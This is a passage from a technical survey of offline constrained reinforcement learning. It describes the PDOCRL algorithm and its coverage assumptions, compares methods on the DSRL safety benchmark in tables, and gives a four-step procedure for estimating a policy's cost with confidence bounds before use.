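With general function classes, an actor-critic method has a further problem. To update its multipliers, it has to estimate the cost of every policy it tries along the way, and the log may not cover those policies. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, avoid this by searching over ratios and making the policy a variable in the Lagrangian:

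(1−γ) E[Q(s₀,π)] + E_D[ w(s,a) (r_λ(s,a) + γQ(s′,π) − Q(s,a)) ] + Σ_i λ_i b_i

where r_λ = r − Σ_i λ_i c_i. Apart from the budget term, this is the doubly robust estimate of π's penalised return. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, raises it over w and π and lowers it over Q and λ.

In each round, the algorithm takes four standard steps. It updates the ratios with a gradient step and shifts the policy towards actions with high Q. It then sets Q to the function in its class that minimises the Lagrangian. Finally, it puts the multipliers' whole permitted total on the most violated budget, or sets them all to zero if the policy meets every budget. After the last round, it outputs a policy chosen at random from those of all rounds.

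The multipliers may sum to at most 1 + 1/φ, where φ is the slack that some policy achieves on every budget. Relaxing the budgets by v can raise the best return by at most v/φ, but the penalty for exceeding a budget by v can reach (1 + 1/φ)v, which outweighs any gain in return by at least v.

Ko and colleagues show that a saddle point can give a suboptimal policy, as it can in problems without cost constraints. This can happen even if the optimal solution is realizable and the function class for Q contains the optimal action values for every choice of multipliers. They rule it out by assuming that the class contains the action values of every candidate policy, both for the reward alone and for the reward combined with each constraint at the maximum multiplier. They call this condition strong and hope to weaken it.

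The table compares the three bounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors except the logarithms of the class sizes. The first and last rows also omit the dependence on φ, and the last omits γ.

| Method | Functions | Transitions | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPDL | Full tables | (n+k)C/((1−γ)²ε²) | None |
| Hong and Tewari | d linear features | C²d³/((1−γ)²φ²ε²) | Up to ε |
| PDOCRL | General classes W, Π and 𝒬 | C² log(k\|W\|\|Π\|\|𝒬\|)/ε² | Up to ε |

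Ko and colleagues also prove that imitating a reweighted log can fail. In their example, the ratios imply an optimal policy, but imitation chooses the worse of two candidate policies with probability at least one quarter, however long the log. The ratios are wrong in a state where the action doesn't matter, and fitting the policy to that state worsens its fit in the state where the action does matter. A policy class that could fit each state separately would avoid the problem.

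### A shared benchmark

Most papers on recent methods report results on DSRL, a collection of logs for 38 tasks in which simulated robots or cars must avoid hazards. The cost score is the cost divided by its limit, so a policy passes if its average score is at most 1. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) notes that this tests the average cost of an episode, not safety in every state.

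The next table gives average reward and cost from the CORSDICE experiments, which used five seeds. BC-Safe imitates only the safe trajectories. BCQ-Lag trains a cost critic and a multiplier.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium, 21 tasks | Bullet, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks | Tasks with cost below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.45 / 0.18 | 30 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.56 / 3.15 | 0.75 / 1.78 | 1.33 / 2.43 | 6 |
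| COptiDICE | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.59 / 1.47 | 0.73 / 1.58 | 12 |
| CORSDICE | 0.40 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.62 / 0.85 | 38 |

COptiDICE's upper bound on cost did not keep it within the limit on most of these tasks. CORSDICE's average cost was within the limit on all of them, but it was above 0.9 on ten, so individual runs may well have exceeded the limit. Imitating safe trajectories is a strong baseline, with a reward only 0.05 below CORSDICE's on the first two groups.

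Other methods condition the policy on a cost budget. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) predicts actions from a target return and a target cost. In a comparison on 26 tasks with tighter limits, CDT met the cost limit on eight. A version of CORSDICE with a diffusion policy met it on all 26, as did FISOR, which combines a diffusion policy with an analysis of which states let the agent stay safe. The CORSDICE version's average reward was higher than FISOR's in two of the three task groups and about the same in the third. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also conditions its policy on a budget, but trains the cost critic, reward critic and policy in separate loops, so the policy's errors don't feed back into the cost critic.

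PDOCRL was the only method in Ko and colleagues' comparison to keep its cost below 1 on all eight Bullet tasks. Its cost and reward both averaged 0.30, while BC-Safe's reward averaged 0.52. On three tasks PDOCRL's reward was 0.03 or less, so it is safe partly because it achieves very little. A variant that extracted the policy from the ratios did much worse, with a reward of −0.22 and a cost of 1.96. COptiDICE's average cost on the same eight tasks is 2.55 in this comparison and 1.47 in the table above, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

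Some methods need less information about costs. *DexDICE* (2026) learns from ten high-reward trajectories, ten safe ones and the unlabelled log, and met the cost limit on 31 of 38 tasks. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) ranks trajectories by a learned safety score, imitates those ranked safest, and uses 200 yes-or-no labels to test whether too many of the selected trajectories are unsafe. If it selects the top 15%, about 30 of the labelled trajectories fall in the selection. At most four of these can be unsafe if the user wants 90% confidence that no more than a quarter of all selected trajectories are unsafe. If the test fails, the method does not certify the data.

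The certificate applies to the training data, not to the policy. Haroon and Fleming's policies met the budget on 12 of 15 tasks, although the method certified the data for only four tasks. They also found that CDT exceeded the budget on eight navigation tasks, even with its cost target set to a fifth of the budget, but stayed within budget when trained on certified data.

### Checking a policy before use

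A user should set aside some whole trajectories before training and use them to check the policy that will actually run.

1. **Estimate the cost independently.** Fit new density ratios and a cost critic for the final policy, and compare their two estimates with the doubly robust one. Suppose the policy is the earlier one with a true cost of 0.50, the ratio on (2,stay) is 1.8 instead of 2.0, and the critic's values are all 10% too low. Both estimates are then 0.45, so they agree and are both wrong. The doubly robust estimate is 0.495, which exposes the error.

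2. **Compute an upper confidence bound.** Resample whole trajectories, since transitions within one are correlated, and refit the ratios and critic each time. Lee and colleagues considered this too expensive to repeat during training, but a single final check is affordable. With ten budgets, each needs a confidence level of 99.5% for all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, which makes the margins about 57% wider.

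3. **Check the coverage of costly pairs.** If the log of the two-state example lacked (2,stay), the estimated cost of every policy would be zero. A safe rule is to estimate the covered occupancy with FORE's version for missing coverage and charge the maximum cost for the rest. For the policy that moves at once, the rest is 0.9, so the bound on its cost is 0.9, which is also its true cost. If only a handful of logged transitions carry most of the estimated cost, the confidence bound is unreliable.

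4. **Require a margin on the budget.** Accept the policy only if the upper bound, including the charge for missing coverage, is within the budget. With exact ratios and a budget of 0.45, an estimate of 0.43 passes at 95% confidence only if it comes from at least 3,800 or so independent transitions.

If a policy fails, the user can retrain it with a smaller budget. Each further test on the same held-out trajectories raises the chance that a bad policy passes by luck, so the user should decide in advance how many tests to allow and divide the 5% error probability among them.
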